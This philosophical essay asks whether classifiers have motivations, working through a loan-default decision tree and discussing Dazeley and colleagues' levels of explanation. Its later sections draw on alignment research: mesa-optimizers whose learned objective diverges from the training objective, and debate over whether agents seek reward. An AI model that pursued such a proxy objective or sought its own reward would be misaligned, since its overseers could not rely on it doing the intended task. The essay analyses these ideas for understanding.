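# Do Prediction Models Have Motivations? What It Means to Explain Why a Classifier Does What It Does

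## What is a prediction model, and what would a motivation in one be?

A prediction model is a function, learned from data, that maps an input to an estimate of an unknown output, such as the class an image belongs to or the probability that a borrower will default. Doctors, courts and lenders use such models to make decisions about people, who often ask the reasons for a decision. When a person made the decision, the answer usually includes a motive. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a prediction model has anything like a motive. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) wrote that there is no need to justify the motivations or desires of a neural network that classifies images, "as it has none".

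Some people hold that a system trained only to predict has no motivation, or only a trivial one, so a question about its motives is really a request for an account of its behaviour across all inputs. Others disagree, for one of two reasons. Some, such as Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argue that people can usefully explain a model's decisions by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Others argue that training for prediction can produce real goals.

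Dazeley and colleagues allow that some machines can have motives. They list several explanations that a self-driving car ought to be able to give after hitting a pedestrian. It might not have recognised a person pushing a bicycle, it might have been motivated to stay in the right-hand lane because an exit was coming up, or it might have believed the person was giving way. On their account, only explanations like the first apply to an image classifier. Its whole task is to turn pixels into a label, so an explanation need only identify the parts of the image or network that determined the label.

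### How three kinds of model learn and run

Decision trees, random forests and neural classifiers are all trained and run in separate steps. Training uses past cases with known outcomes to produce a function, and running applies that function to a new case. In the scikit-learn software library, these steps are separate commands, "fit" and "predict" (*Decision Trees*).

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. Each record gives the borrower's income, low or high, and how many payments they had missed on earlier debts. The lender wants a decision tree, a set of if-then tests that sorts borrowers into groups and assigns a forecast to each group. To keep the tree small, the lender limits it to one test.

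The training procedure tries candidate splits, each consisting of a feature and a threshold, and scores every split by how mixed the resulting groups are. A common score is Gini impurity. Zhou's *A Simple Explanation of Gini Impurity* explains it as the probability of mislabeling a randomly chosen case in a group if its label is assigned at random according to the shares of the classes in that group. For a group in which a share p defaulted, the formula is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². The impurity is zero when every member had the same outcome and 0.5 when half defaulted.

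| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.48 |
| Two or more missed payments | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Fewer than two missed payments | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.278 |
| Low income | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| High income | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.42 |

Before any split the impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. To score a split, the procedure averages the impurities of the two groups and weights each by its size:

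- split on missed payments: 0.40 × 0.375 + 0.60 × 0.278 ≈ 0.317
- split on income: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.46

The procedure keeps the split with the lower figure, so the tree splits on missed payments. In each final group, or leaf, the predicted probability of default is the share of its borrowers who defaulted, which is 75% for those with two or more missed payments and about 17% for those with fewer. The predicted label is the more common outcome in the leaf. Of the original 100 borrowers, the tree labels 40 as defaulters, 10 of whom repaid, and 60 as repayers, 10 of whom defaulted, so it misclassifies 20 in total.

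The training objective, meaning the quantity that training reduces, measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the outcomes, not how many labels are wrong. The income split shows the difference. With no split, the best single label is "repaid" for everybody, which is wrong 40 times. Splitting on income still leaves 40 wrong labels: 25 in the low-income group, whichever label the tree attaches to it, and 15 in the high-income group. Yet the split is an improvement by the training objective, because impurity falls from 0.48 to 0.46. With two classes, Gini impurity is exactly twice the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The lender could have chosen another objective. Entropy, a common alternative that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, favours the same split here. It falls from 0.673 to 0.495 with missed payments,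 but only to 0.652 with income.

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) trained each tree on a fresh sample drawn with replacement from the original cases, which leaves out about a third of them. At each node, the procedure could choose only from a small random group of inputs, and the trees grew to full size without pruning. To classify a new case, the software runs it through every tree and outputs the class that the most trees predict. The scikit-learn version, described in *Ensemble methods*, averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes.

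If the lender grew a forest with one randomly chosen input per node, about half of the trees would begin by splitting on income, which is the worse split. But the randomness makes the trees' mistakes less alike, so the vote cancels some of them out. On a German credit data set of 1,000 cases, Breiman estimated an error rate of 33.3% for the individual trees and 24.4% for the forest.

A neural classifier computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs that define how inputs lead to outputs. Engineers collect labelled examples, and the network turns each example into one score per category. An objective function measures the error, which is the distance between those scores and the desired ones. The learning algorithm then computes a gradient, which indicates for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly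 (LeCun et al., 2015). It adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process many times. Once trained, the network computes its scores by arithmetic with the final weights.

A very small network for the loan data needs only two weights, a starting level and an amount to add for borrowers with two or more missed payments. A fixed formula converts the sum into a probability. With both weights at zero, the output is 50% for everyone, which is too low for the group in which 30 of 40 defaulted and too high for the group in which 10 of 60 did. Training therefore raises the first group's output and lowers the second's until they settle at 75% and about 17%. These are the same figures as the tree's, so the two procedures have produced the same function even though they have almost no steps in common.

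### Four possible bearers of a motivation

Suppose that an applicant, Maria, has three missed payments on record, and the lender refuses her a loan on the strength of the tree's forecast. She asks what the model's motivation was. Her question could be about any of four things:

- The training procedure, which compared the candidate splits and kept the one with the lower impurity. It ran on old records and finished before Maria applied.
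- The trained function, which consists of one test on missed payments and two probabilities. The impurity formula does not occur in it, and neither does income.
- The deployed system, meaning the software that fetches Maria's record, runs the function, compares the probability with a cut-off and sends the letter. With a cut-off of 50% the system refuses Maria and accepts applicants with fewer than two missed payments. With a cut-off of 10% it refuses everybody, although the function is the same.
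- The people who chose the data, the objective and the cut-off. They have motives in the ordinary sense, such as losing less money on bad loans.

An answer can be true of one of these and false of another. "It wanted to avoid losses" is a fair description of the lender but a doubtful one of the function, which returns 75% for Maria whether the lender means to refuse high-risk applicants or to seek them out and charge them more. Dazeley and colleagues notice a similar gap even in systems designed to pursue goals, such as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, because the user or engineer usually defines the goal. Everyone agrees that the lender has motives. They disagree mostly about the trained function, and sometimes about the system around it.

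The loan tree is a convenient test because nothing in it is hidden. Zerilli calls a model "fathomable" when a person can take it in all at once, and "intelligible" when a person can inspect it piece by piece. Random forests are intelligible but too big to be fathomable. Deep networks are neither, and Zerilli says the same of human beings. We can ask anyone who thinks the loan tree has a motivation to point to it. Failing to find one by inspecting a large network would be much weaker evidence that it has none.

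### Motivation, desire, reasons and explanations

A motivation is an internal state that moves a system toward some outcome. For the loan tree to have one, some state of the tree would have to move its output toward an outcome such as accurate forecasts or fewer bad loans. The simple comparison of Maria's three missed payments with the threshold of two would have to be such a state or hide one.

Desire is the main case of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one if she has to wait, and find her thoughts returning to it. On the most widely held theory, only the disposition to act is essential to desire, while rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning. On the standard view, a desire is a state directed at an outcome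 that combines with belief to produce action. Nora wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and so goes there. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, stresses that this account identifies desire by its role rather than by any particular feeling. A machine's lack of feelings would therefore not be enough to show that it has no desires. A desire in the loan tree would be a state directed at an outcome, such as a correct forecast, that combined with something like a belief about Maria to produce the output "default".

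Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acted on, whether or not it was a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. If the minister is corrupt, her motivating reason might instead be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

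In the loan case, 30 of the 40 past borrowers with records like Maria's defaulted. That fact counts in favour of refusing her, so it is a normative reason for the lender, and would be even if the lender had never looked at the records. If a loan officer refuses Maria because of her three missed payments, the missed payments are the officer's motivating reason. The tree's output also depends on those payments, but they are the tree's motivating reason only if comparing a number with a threshold is a way of acting in light of that number.

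A reason can explain an act without motivating it, so the fact that the missed payments explain the output does not show that the model had a motivating reason. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but his motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself, which never happened. A desire is not a motivating reason in this vocabulary either, since Othello's reason is what he thinks Desdemona has done and not his wish for revenge. Asking what a model wanted is therefore different from asking what its reason was, and in principle neither question might have an answer even if the model's output had a complete explanation.

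Explanations of that kind can be local or global. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. The tree predicted default for Maria because she had missed three payments, and it would have predicted repayment if she had missed only one. Her income made no difference. A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves across all its inputs. The loan tree predicts default, with a probability of 75%, for anyone with two or more missed payments, and repayment, with a default risk of about 17%, for everyone else. For most models in use, a global explanation would be long, and for a deep network it would perhaps be impossible to state in terms a person could follow.

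## Is asking for a classifier's motivation the same as asking for a global explanation?

Dazeley and colleagues deny that an image classifier has motives. They consider decision trees, random forests, convolutional networks (neural networks suited to images), naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and regressions, and write that such models have no motivation beyond a "programmed and global need to make a prediction". Explaining that motivation would therefore "equate to the incorporation of a global explanation". If they are right, Maria worded her question about the loan tree's motive badly, but it has a good answer, which is the rule that the tree applies to every borrower.

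### Levels of explanation and the vervet monkey

The claim is part of a scheme that sorts explanations by how much of a mind they attribute to a system. Dazeley and colleagues adapted the scheme from cognitive ethology, which studies what animals know and want by observing their behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar series of levels in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), with vervet monkeys as his example.

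Vervets give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and pythons. Zuberbühler reports in *Intentional communication in primates* that when researchers play a recording of the snake call, other vervets stand on two legs and scan the area. The listeners evidently treat the call as meaningful, but the caller may not have intended to inform anyone. At order zero, the lowest of Dennett's levels, the monkey recognises a python and the sight triggers the call. At the first order, the caller wants the others to do something. At the second, it wants them to recognise that there is a python.

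Dazeley and colleagues widen the first order to cover any belief or desire, whether or not it concerns an audience. Their four main levels are:

| Level | What explains the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | The immediate input | A vervet sees a snake and gives the alarm automatically |
| Disposition (first-order) | Internal beliefs, desires or goals | A vervet that desires sweet fruit moves toward a rich colour in the trees |
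| Social (second-order) | What the agent takes others to think or want | A zoo vervet sees a keeper with a bucket and concludes that the keeper intends to feed it |
| Cultural (nth-order) | What the agent takes others to expect of it | Two Australian walkers on a collision course each step to the left |

The fruit example shows why they think the disposition level is necessary. A reactive explanation would include only the fact that the monkey saw a rich colour. But a monkey with no appetite for fruit could have seen the same colour and stayed where it was, so the desire for fruit is needed to explain why this monkey moved.

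Ethologists need evidence before they assign an animal to a higher level. Zuberbühler describes an experiment in which male Thomas langurs saw a model tiger and kept calling until every member of the group had called back. An automatic reaction to the tiger would not depend on who had answered. Zuberbühler concludes from this and similar studies that primate alarm calls are at least first-order. The evidence for higher levels is weaker. Cheney and Seyfarth argue in *Why Animals Don't Have Language* that animals lack even a rudimentary theory of mind, a grasp of what others think. In their view, the calls work like words only because they evoke the same responses in listeners as the predators do.

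The loan tree would fail the langur test. If the lender ignores the 75% it returns for Maria's record, the tree does not repeat or change its output. This is only weak evidence for placing the tree at the reactive level, because a function that gives one output per input has no opportunity to persist.

### The argument in steps

Dazeley and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. It can be set out as follows:

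1. A disposition explanation explains a decision by an internal state, such as a belief or desire, that motivated it.
2. The prediction models on their list have no internal motivation except the need to make a prediction from their inputs.
3. That need is the same whatever the input is.
4. An explanation of the model's motivation would therefore concern the model as a whole, not one decision.
5. An explanation that concerns the model as a whole is a global explanation.
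6. So explaining the model's motivation amounts to giving a global explanation, and there is little point in asking for a disposition explanation of a single decision.

Steps 1, 2 and 6 follow their text closely, and steps 3 to 5 supply what the argument needs to connect them. Step 5 is doubtful because "global" has two meanings. The need to predict is global because it is present for every input, whereas an explanation is global if it describes what the model does with every input. A fact can hold for every input without helping to describe what the model does. For example, the loan tree may run on the same server for every applicant, but knowing this would not help anyone work out which applicants the tree labels as defaulters.

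### How people produce a global explanation

A person can read the rule about missed payments directly from the loan tree. A forest of several hundred trees is too large to read this way, so analysts use indirect methods. We can see how much each method recovers by applying it to the loan tree, whose rules we already know in full.

One method is to build a surrogate tree. The analyst runs the large model on many cases and trains a small tree to reproduce its outputs instead of the real outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. A surrogate for the small neural network described earlier would agree with it on every case, since that network and the loan tree compute the same function. A large forest is harder to imitate. If a surrogate with one test agreed with the forest on 90 of 100 borrowers, the lender would have a simple rule, but it would misdescribe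 how the forest treats the other ten.

Permutation importance, which Breiman used in his work on random forests, measures how much a model depends on each input. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases and counts the additional errors. The loan tree normally mislabels 20 of the 100 borrowers. After the analyst shuffles the missed-payments column, each borrower has a 40% chance of receiving a record with two or more missed payments. On average, the tree then mislabels 24 of the 60 repayers and 24 of the 40 defaulters, or 48 in total. The importance of missed payments is therefore 28 additional errors per 100 borrowers. Shuffling income adds none. These figures rank the inputs but do not show whether missed payments raise or lower the predicted risk.

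A partial dependence plot shows the direction of an input's effect. The analyst sets one input to the same value for every borrower, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for each value gives a curve. For the loan tree, the curve for missed payments stays at about 17% for zero and one, then jumps to 75% at two. The curve for income is flat at 40%. In other models, a flat curve can hide an effect. If higher income raised the predicted risk for one group and lowered it equally for another group of the same size, the average would stay the same.

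Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages the results over every possible order. The loan tree's average output is 40%, so Maria's 75% leaves a gap of 35 percentage points, all attributed to her missed payments and none to her income. For borrowers with fewer than two missed payments, the contribution of missed payments is about −23 points. To get a global figure, analysts often average the absolute values of these local contributions. This gives 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 23.3 = 28 points for missed payments, and zero for income.

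The zero for income depends on how the analyst fills in the missed payments before revealing them. The calculation above drew them at random from all borrowers, but the analyst could instead draw them only from borrowers with the same income. Suppose Maria has a low income, as do 30 of the 40 borrowers with two or more missed payments and 20 of the other 60. The tree's average output for low-income borrowers is then about 52%, so revealing Maria's income first raises the expected output by 12 points, while revealing it after the missed payments adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives her income about 6 of the 35 points, even though the tree has no test on income.

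Both calculations are correct, but the random draw shows which inputs the tree uses, while the restricted draw also gives credit to inputs from which an observer could guess the tree's output. Correlated inputs also cause problems for permutation importance and partial dependence, because both methods feed the model combinations of values that may rarely occur among real borrowers. When a model is too large to read, an analyst cannot check the result against the model's rule, so it would be unwise to rely on a single method.

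An analyst could carry out all of these procedures without knowing whether the lender had trained the tree with Gini impurity or something else.

### One objective, two functions

Suppose the lender decides that its records of missed payments are unreliable, deletes that column, and trains a new tree with the same objective. The only possible split left is on income. It still lowers the impurity a little, so the procedure makes it. The new tree predicts a 50% chance of default for low-income borrowers and 30% for high-income borrowers.

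The global explanation has changed completely. If Maria has a high income, her predicted risk falls from 75% to 30%, and a lender with a 50% cut-off now accepts her. Yet both trees have the same "need to make a prediction". Someone who knew only the training objective would not know which tree the lender was using, and so could not tell Maria whether her missed payments mattered.

Dazeley and colleagues retell a story, which they call an urban legend, that illustrates the same point. Engineers trained a system to recognise tanks in photographs, but they had taken the pictures with tanks in the morning and those without in the afternoon. The system learned to sort the photographs by the direction of the shadows. Saying that it was trained to recognise tanks would have correctly described its objective but would have been a poor guide to the function it learned.

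### Two objectives, one function

The reverse can also happen. The table scores the original loan data by three possible objectives, with lower figures being better.

| Candidate | Gini impurity | Entropy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.48 | 0.673 | 40 |
| Split on income | 0.46 | 0.652 | 40 |
| Split on missed payments | 0.317 | 0.495 | 20 |

The split on missed payments scores best on all three objectives. If each leaf reports the share of its borrowers who defaulted, the three trees give the same output for every possible borrower. A complete global explanation of one tree therefore also fully explains the others, so nobody could tell from it which objective the lender chose.

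The choice of objective can matter on other data. Take 100 different borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. The lender can split them by region into two groups of 50, with 32 defaults in one and 8 in the other. Or it can separate 26 homeowners, all of whom repaid, from 74 other borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. Lower scores are better on both Gini impurity and entropy. Region scores slightly better on Gini impurity, at 0.365 against 0.368, but home ownership scores better on entropy, at 0.510 against 0.547, because entropy gives more weight to having a group whose outcome is certain. The objective is therefore part of the reason the lender's tree tests for home ownership and not region, but a description of what the tree does with each borrower would not include it.

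If a classifier's motivation is its training objective, then asking for its motivation is therefore not the same as asking for a global explanation. Training uses the objective to select a function, and a global explanation describes the function selected. That function also depends on the data and the available inputs, and either the objective or the explanation can change while the other stays the same.

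Dazeley and colleagues could reply by widening the idea of a global explanation, which they first describe as an account of a system's behaviour across all outputs. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) say in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that a global explanation may also trace a classifier's overall results back to its hyper-parameters or to groups of training cases. Hyper-parameters are settings that people choose before training, such as Gini or entropy in scikit-learn. In this wider sense, a global explanation could include the objective. But it would then explain how the model came about as well as what it does, and the objective would still be only one part of it.

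A more modest reading of the claim is that a description of a classifier's overall behaviour would usually be more useful to people who ask about its motives. This is plausible, since Maria would learn more from the rule about missed payments than from hearing that the tree was built by minimising Gini impurity. But this is advice about which question to answer, and it does not show that the two questions are the same.

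Someone might also defend equating the two questions by holding that a statement about what a system wants is only a compact description of what it does in various circumstances. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers this view of animals in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* and rejects it. One difficulty is that a mere summary of a vervet's movements toward fruit would not explain any of them. The loan tree's rule does explain its outputs, because it both describes them all and is the mechanism that produces them. But a rule can do this without being a desire, as the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

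### Which systems have motivations on this account?

Even if the two requests are different, Dazeley and colleagues could be right that classifiers lack motivations and other systems have them. But their own definitions make this distinction hard to draw. They define a desire as a predefined or learnt aim to acquire or achieve something, and they note that AI researchers often use the word interchangeably with "objective" or "goal". A programmed need to make predictions seems to fit that definition. They later write that all AI systems have an "implicit built-in set of motivations", which an engineer can supply just by providing training examples. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that an image classifier has none.

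The best reply relies on the word "implicit". An engineer's choice of training examples and objective sets a standard of success for the system, which we could call an implicit motivation. An explicit motivation would be something the system uses when it runs, such as a stored goal, and the loan tree has no stored goal. "It has none" would then mean that it has no explicit motivation. This would leave open whether the implicit one belongs to the trained model or only to the people and procedure that produced it. This reading makes the paper consistent only if its definition of desire no longer counts every predefined aim. Otherwise classifiers do have a desire, and one could object only that it is trivial, as Zerilli holds.

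Their treatment of Bayesian networks raises a separate difficulty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. Dazeley and colleagues include these networks among the approaches that have, or can use, some notion of belief or desire, but they put naive Bayes among the models that have no motivation beyond the need to predict. A naive Bayes classifier is itself a Bayesian network, in which the only arrows run from the class to each input.

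For the loan data, the arrows run from default to missed payments and to income. The network starts with a 40% chance that a borrower defaults. Among defaulters, 75% have missed two or more payments and 62.5% have a low income. Among repayers, the figures are about 17% and 42%. If Maria has missed two or more payments and has a low income, the product for default is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.188, and the product for repayment is 0.6 × 0.167 × 0.417 = 0.042. Her probability of default is therefore 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.042), or about 82%. If this revision from 40% to 82% amounts to a belief in a Bayesian network, it must in naive Bayes too, because the calculation is the same.

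Dazeley and colleagues could answer that they are classifying typical uses. Engineers often build a larger Bayesian network into a system that keeps track of things it cannot currently observe and uses the probabilities to choose actions, whereas they typically use naive Bayes only to produce a label. This distinction is reasonable, but it applies to whole systems, so a loan tree whose 75% feeds into a calculation of expected profit would be in the same category as the Bayesian network. Dazeley and colleagues could also point out that they grant such systems belief "and/or" desire. On the standard view, belief alone does not motivate anything, so a Bayesian network could have beliefs and still have no motivation.

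The two lists also mix different kinds of thing. Trees and convolutional networks are trained functions. Evolutionary algorithms and A* (a method for finding the shortest route through a network), which Dazeley and colleagues credit with some notion of belief or desire, are procedures that search for a good solution. The procedure that built the loan tree also searched, among candidate splits. A like-for-like comparison would pair A* with the training procedure, or the loan tree with the route that A* returns, and nobody would say that the route has a desire.

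Dazeley and colleagues say that disposition explanations are "not particularly useful" even for many systems on the goal-directed list, because those systems generally have a single goal defined by a user or engineer. This looks like a concession, since it puts a reinforcement learning agent with one fixed goal in much the same position as a classifier. I think it is also the most defensible part of their view, if we separate it from their claim about what classifiers have. A goal that never changes cannot explain why a system treated one case differently from another, though stating the goal may still inform someone who did not know it.

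### When a goal does explain a decision

Goals explain more when a system has several. Dazeley and colleagues describe a robot that takes the long way around a room because a vase stands in a narrow part of the direct route. Its main goal is to reach a location, and its secondary goal is to avoid damage. Suppose the direct route is 10 metres long with a 20% chance of breaking the vase, and the detour is 14 metres long with no risk. If the robot treats a breakage as equivalent to 50 extra metres, the direct route counts as 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 metres and the detour as 14, so it takes the detour. If it gives breakages no weight, it takes the direct route.

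The room looks the same in both cases, so a reactive explanation that mentions only the room cannot account for the difference. The route also depends on how much weight the robot currently gives to damage, which a disposition explanation states. The loan tree's output depends only on the borrower's record.

Such an explanation can also connect actions that have little else in common. The same robot might slow down near a glass table and put down a box before opening a cabinet. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett holds that we should use concepts such as belief and desire only if they unify episodes that are otherwise unalike. The loan tree's refusals do not meet this condition, because a single test on missed payments already unifies them.

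In their later work on reinforcement learning, Dazeley and colleagues give two reasons why agents call for different explanations from classifiers. First, a classifier handles each case separately, whereas an agent's actions lead to the next situation it faces, so an explanation can trace a chain of actions toward a long-term goal. Second, some agents choose their own sub-goals or switch between objectives, so the people around them may not know which aim is guiding them at a given moment. They still say that supervised learning, the kind used to train classifiers, has the aim of getting the right answer. In their account, agents differ from classifiers because agents' aims can vary and may be unknown to the people they affect.

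Some agents keep a record from which engineers can read such explanations. Belief-desire-intention agents store their beliefs and goals explicitly, and Dazeley and colleagues cite work in which these agents logged their past states along with their actions. One such agent could explain that it had opened a door because it believed someone was outside.

An observer who cannot inspect an agent's internals has to infer its goals from its behaviour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy graph, which records how often an agent takes each action in each kind of situation and what happens next. This is a global account of the agent's behaviour, but the paper notes that earlier policy graphs were "agnostic to the agent's goals". To add goals, the user proposes possible desires, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates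 how strongly the agent's behaviour at each moment supports attributing to it an intention to fulfil them. So even for an agent, a description of overall behaviour is not enough to say what it is trying to achieve.

A lender could give its software something like the robot's changing objective. Suppose the software switches between the two earlier cut-offs, using 50% in a growth mode and 10% in a cautious mode. It would then accept an applicant with one missed payment in growth mode but refuse him in cautious mode. If he asks why it refused him when it accepted a friend with the same record last month, the right answer is the change of mode rather than the tree's rule.

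## Does the training objective belong to the trained model?

Dazeley and colleagues allow a classifier only one motive, the "need to make a prediction". The word "need" can imply wanting, as it usually does when a person needs a drink, or only a requirement, as when a car needs petrol to run. The loan tree needs a record of missed payments in the second sense, because it can't return a forecast without one. For the tree to need to predict in the first sense, something in it would have to work as a motive. The obvious candidate is the training objective, since training served to reduce prediction error.

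### What happens to the objective after training

The procedure that built the loan tree calculated impurities from the column that records who defaulted. The finished tree contains only a threshold and two probabilities, which are all the software needs to produce Maria's 75%. The scikit-learn library stores each node's impurity alongside the tree so that users can display it in a diagram, but the "predict" command never reads it, so deleting those figures would not change any applicant's forecast.

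The small neural network is similar. Training sets its starting level at −1.61 and the weight for two or more missed payments at 2.71. Maria's total is therefore 1.10, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−1.10)) converts to 75%. The finished network contains these two numbers, but not the recorded outcomes or the error formula that training used to set them.

Nobody could calculate the error of Maria's forecast when she applies, because the loss compares a forecast with an outcome, and hers has not happened yet. A model could at most estimate its own error, and neither the tree nor the network does this.

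*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the term "base objective" for the criterion that training uses to select a model, and states that once training is finished the model's output "no longer depends on the base objective". The objective still helps to explain why the model exists in its present form, but the cause of a thing need not be part of it. For example, a carpenter's wish to earn money may explain why a chair exists without being part of the chair.

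### Selection without an aim

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what something else optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because a designer looked for a shape that would do this, but it has no goal. They say that training likewise optimizes image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers do not usually optimize for anything themselves.

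Philosophers of biology use a similar idea to explain what functions are. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Ruth Millikan's related account ties an item's function to what its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. Both accounts are called etiological because they define function by causal history, and neither implies that a heart wants to pump.

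The test on missed payments is in the loan tree because it separated defaulters from repayers in the old records. On Wright's account, its function is therefore to separate them. Millikan's account applies less directly because the tree has no ancestors, but she allows new items to derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them.

Attributing a function to the tree supplies a standard by which it can fail. Suppose that lending conditions change and only 20% of borrowers like Maria now default. The tree's forecast of 75% is then a malfunction of a sort, like a weak heartbeat, even though the tree was not trying to do anything. The most charitable reading of the "need to make a prediction" is probably that it describes what counts as success for a classifier, which can meet or miss that standard without having a motive.

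A process can select strongly for a result without producing things that aim at it. Evolution is the standard example. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as selecting organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning their success in passing on genes through themselves and their relatives. Plants evolved this way and are not trying to achieve anything. Humans do pursue goals, but spreading their genes is rarely one of them, and some people decide not to have children at all. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the comparison with machine learning would not hold up under intense scrutiny, and we cannot use it to predict what a given training method will produce.

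### Does Turner's argument about reward apply to prediction?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target of a trained reinforcement learning agent. He considers it a mistake to describe these agents as trying to maximize their reward, as textbooks often do.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. The robot has never based a decision on the button, so there is no button-related computation to strengthen. It acquires a tendency to tidy up. If it later became able to predict the effects of pressing the button itself, it would not necessarily press it.

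Turner adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Training would equally reward an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things, and the two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors.

Turner proposes testing whether a system seeks reward by offering it a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. A system that seeks reward would reliably choose the first. His original argument was about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly from reward, without a model of its environment. He has since dropped one part of it, because language models learn about reward from text before any reinforcement begins. Critics think the argument is too narrow.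 According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, since they use an estimate of reward when they run.

Turner says that a similar lesson holds for loss, and his main point does apply. A loss, like a reward, is a signal that training uses to change a system, and the definition of training does not imply that the system seeks that signal. This is even clearer for the loan tree, which never receives its loss as an input and cannot act to change it.

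Other parts of the argument carry over less well. Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the system has already produced, whereas the loss on a labelled example indicates the right output even if the network has never produced it. Tree-building involves no reinforcement, since it just compares candidate splits. Turner's behavioural test can't be applied to the tree either, because low loss and accurate forecasts coincide under a loss like the lender's, so nobody can offer the tree a choice between them.

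That leaves fewer ways for a model to do well on the training data while doing something other than predicting accurately. Outside the training data, it could still do many other things. The tank classifier of legend, for example, would have had a low loss until someone tested it on photos of tanks taken in the afternoon.

### Models that search when they run

The finished models discussed so far do not contain the training objective, but some models do optimize something each time they run. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. They call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, which is used to train the model, while the mesa-objective is whatever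 criterion training found that worked well on the training data. In the maze, the base objective could be "reach a door" and the mesa-objective "reach something red".

Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on how it works inside, and its outputs may not reveal it. Suppose the lender replaces the tree with a program that keeps the old records. When Maria applies, the program tries every forecast from 0% to 100% in steps of one point. It scores each by its average squared error on the 40 past borrowers who had missed two or more payments:

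| Forecast tried | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.1875 |
| 80% | 0.19 |

The program returns 75%. Its forecasts match the tree's for every applicant to the nearest percentage point, but unlike the tree, it is an optimizer. It also contains the training objective, or something very close to it. If any classifier has a need to predict accurately, this one should.

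But an engineer would notice that the best forecast is always the share of the group that defaulted, and would replace the search with a division, 30/40. It is hard to believe that making the program faster in this way would remove a desire from it.

Perhaps the search was too easy to count. A conditional random field, which labels all the items in a sequence together, is a more serious case because no simple formula can replace its search. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) gives the example of finding names in text. "New York" is a location, but "New York Times" is an organization, so a program that labels each word separately will make mistakes. The model therefore assigns a score to each possible sequence of labels. The score is a sum of weighted features, some linking a label to a word and others linking neighbouring labels.

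Consider the three words "New York Times", with only two labels available. Suppose that training has produced these scores:

| Word | Location | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2 | 1 |
| York | 2 | 1 |
| Times | 0 | 3 |

Each pair of neighbouring words with the same label adds 3 more points. Labelling word by word would give location, location, organization, which totals 7 + 3 = 10. Labelling all three words as an organization gives 5 + 6 = 11, the highest of the eight possible totals. To turn each total into a probability, the model raises e to the power of that total and divides by the sum of these values for all eight labellings. The all-organization labelling gets a probability of about 53%.

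If each word can take one of four labels, a ten-word sentence has more than a million possible label sequences. To avoid scoring them all, the software keeps only the best partial sequence ending in each label at each word. It still searches possible outputs for the one that scores highest on an explicit objective, so it meets the definition of an optimizer. Engineers wrote the search and training supplied only the weights, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. But the origin of the search should not affect whether searching amounts to having a goal.

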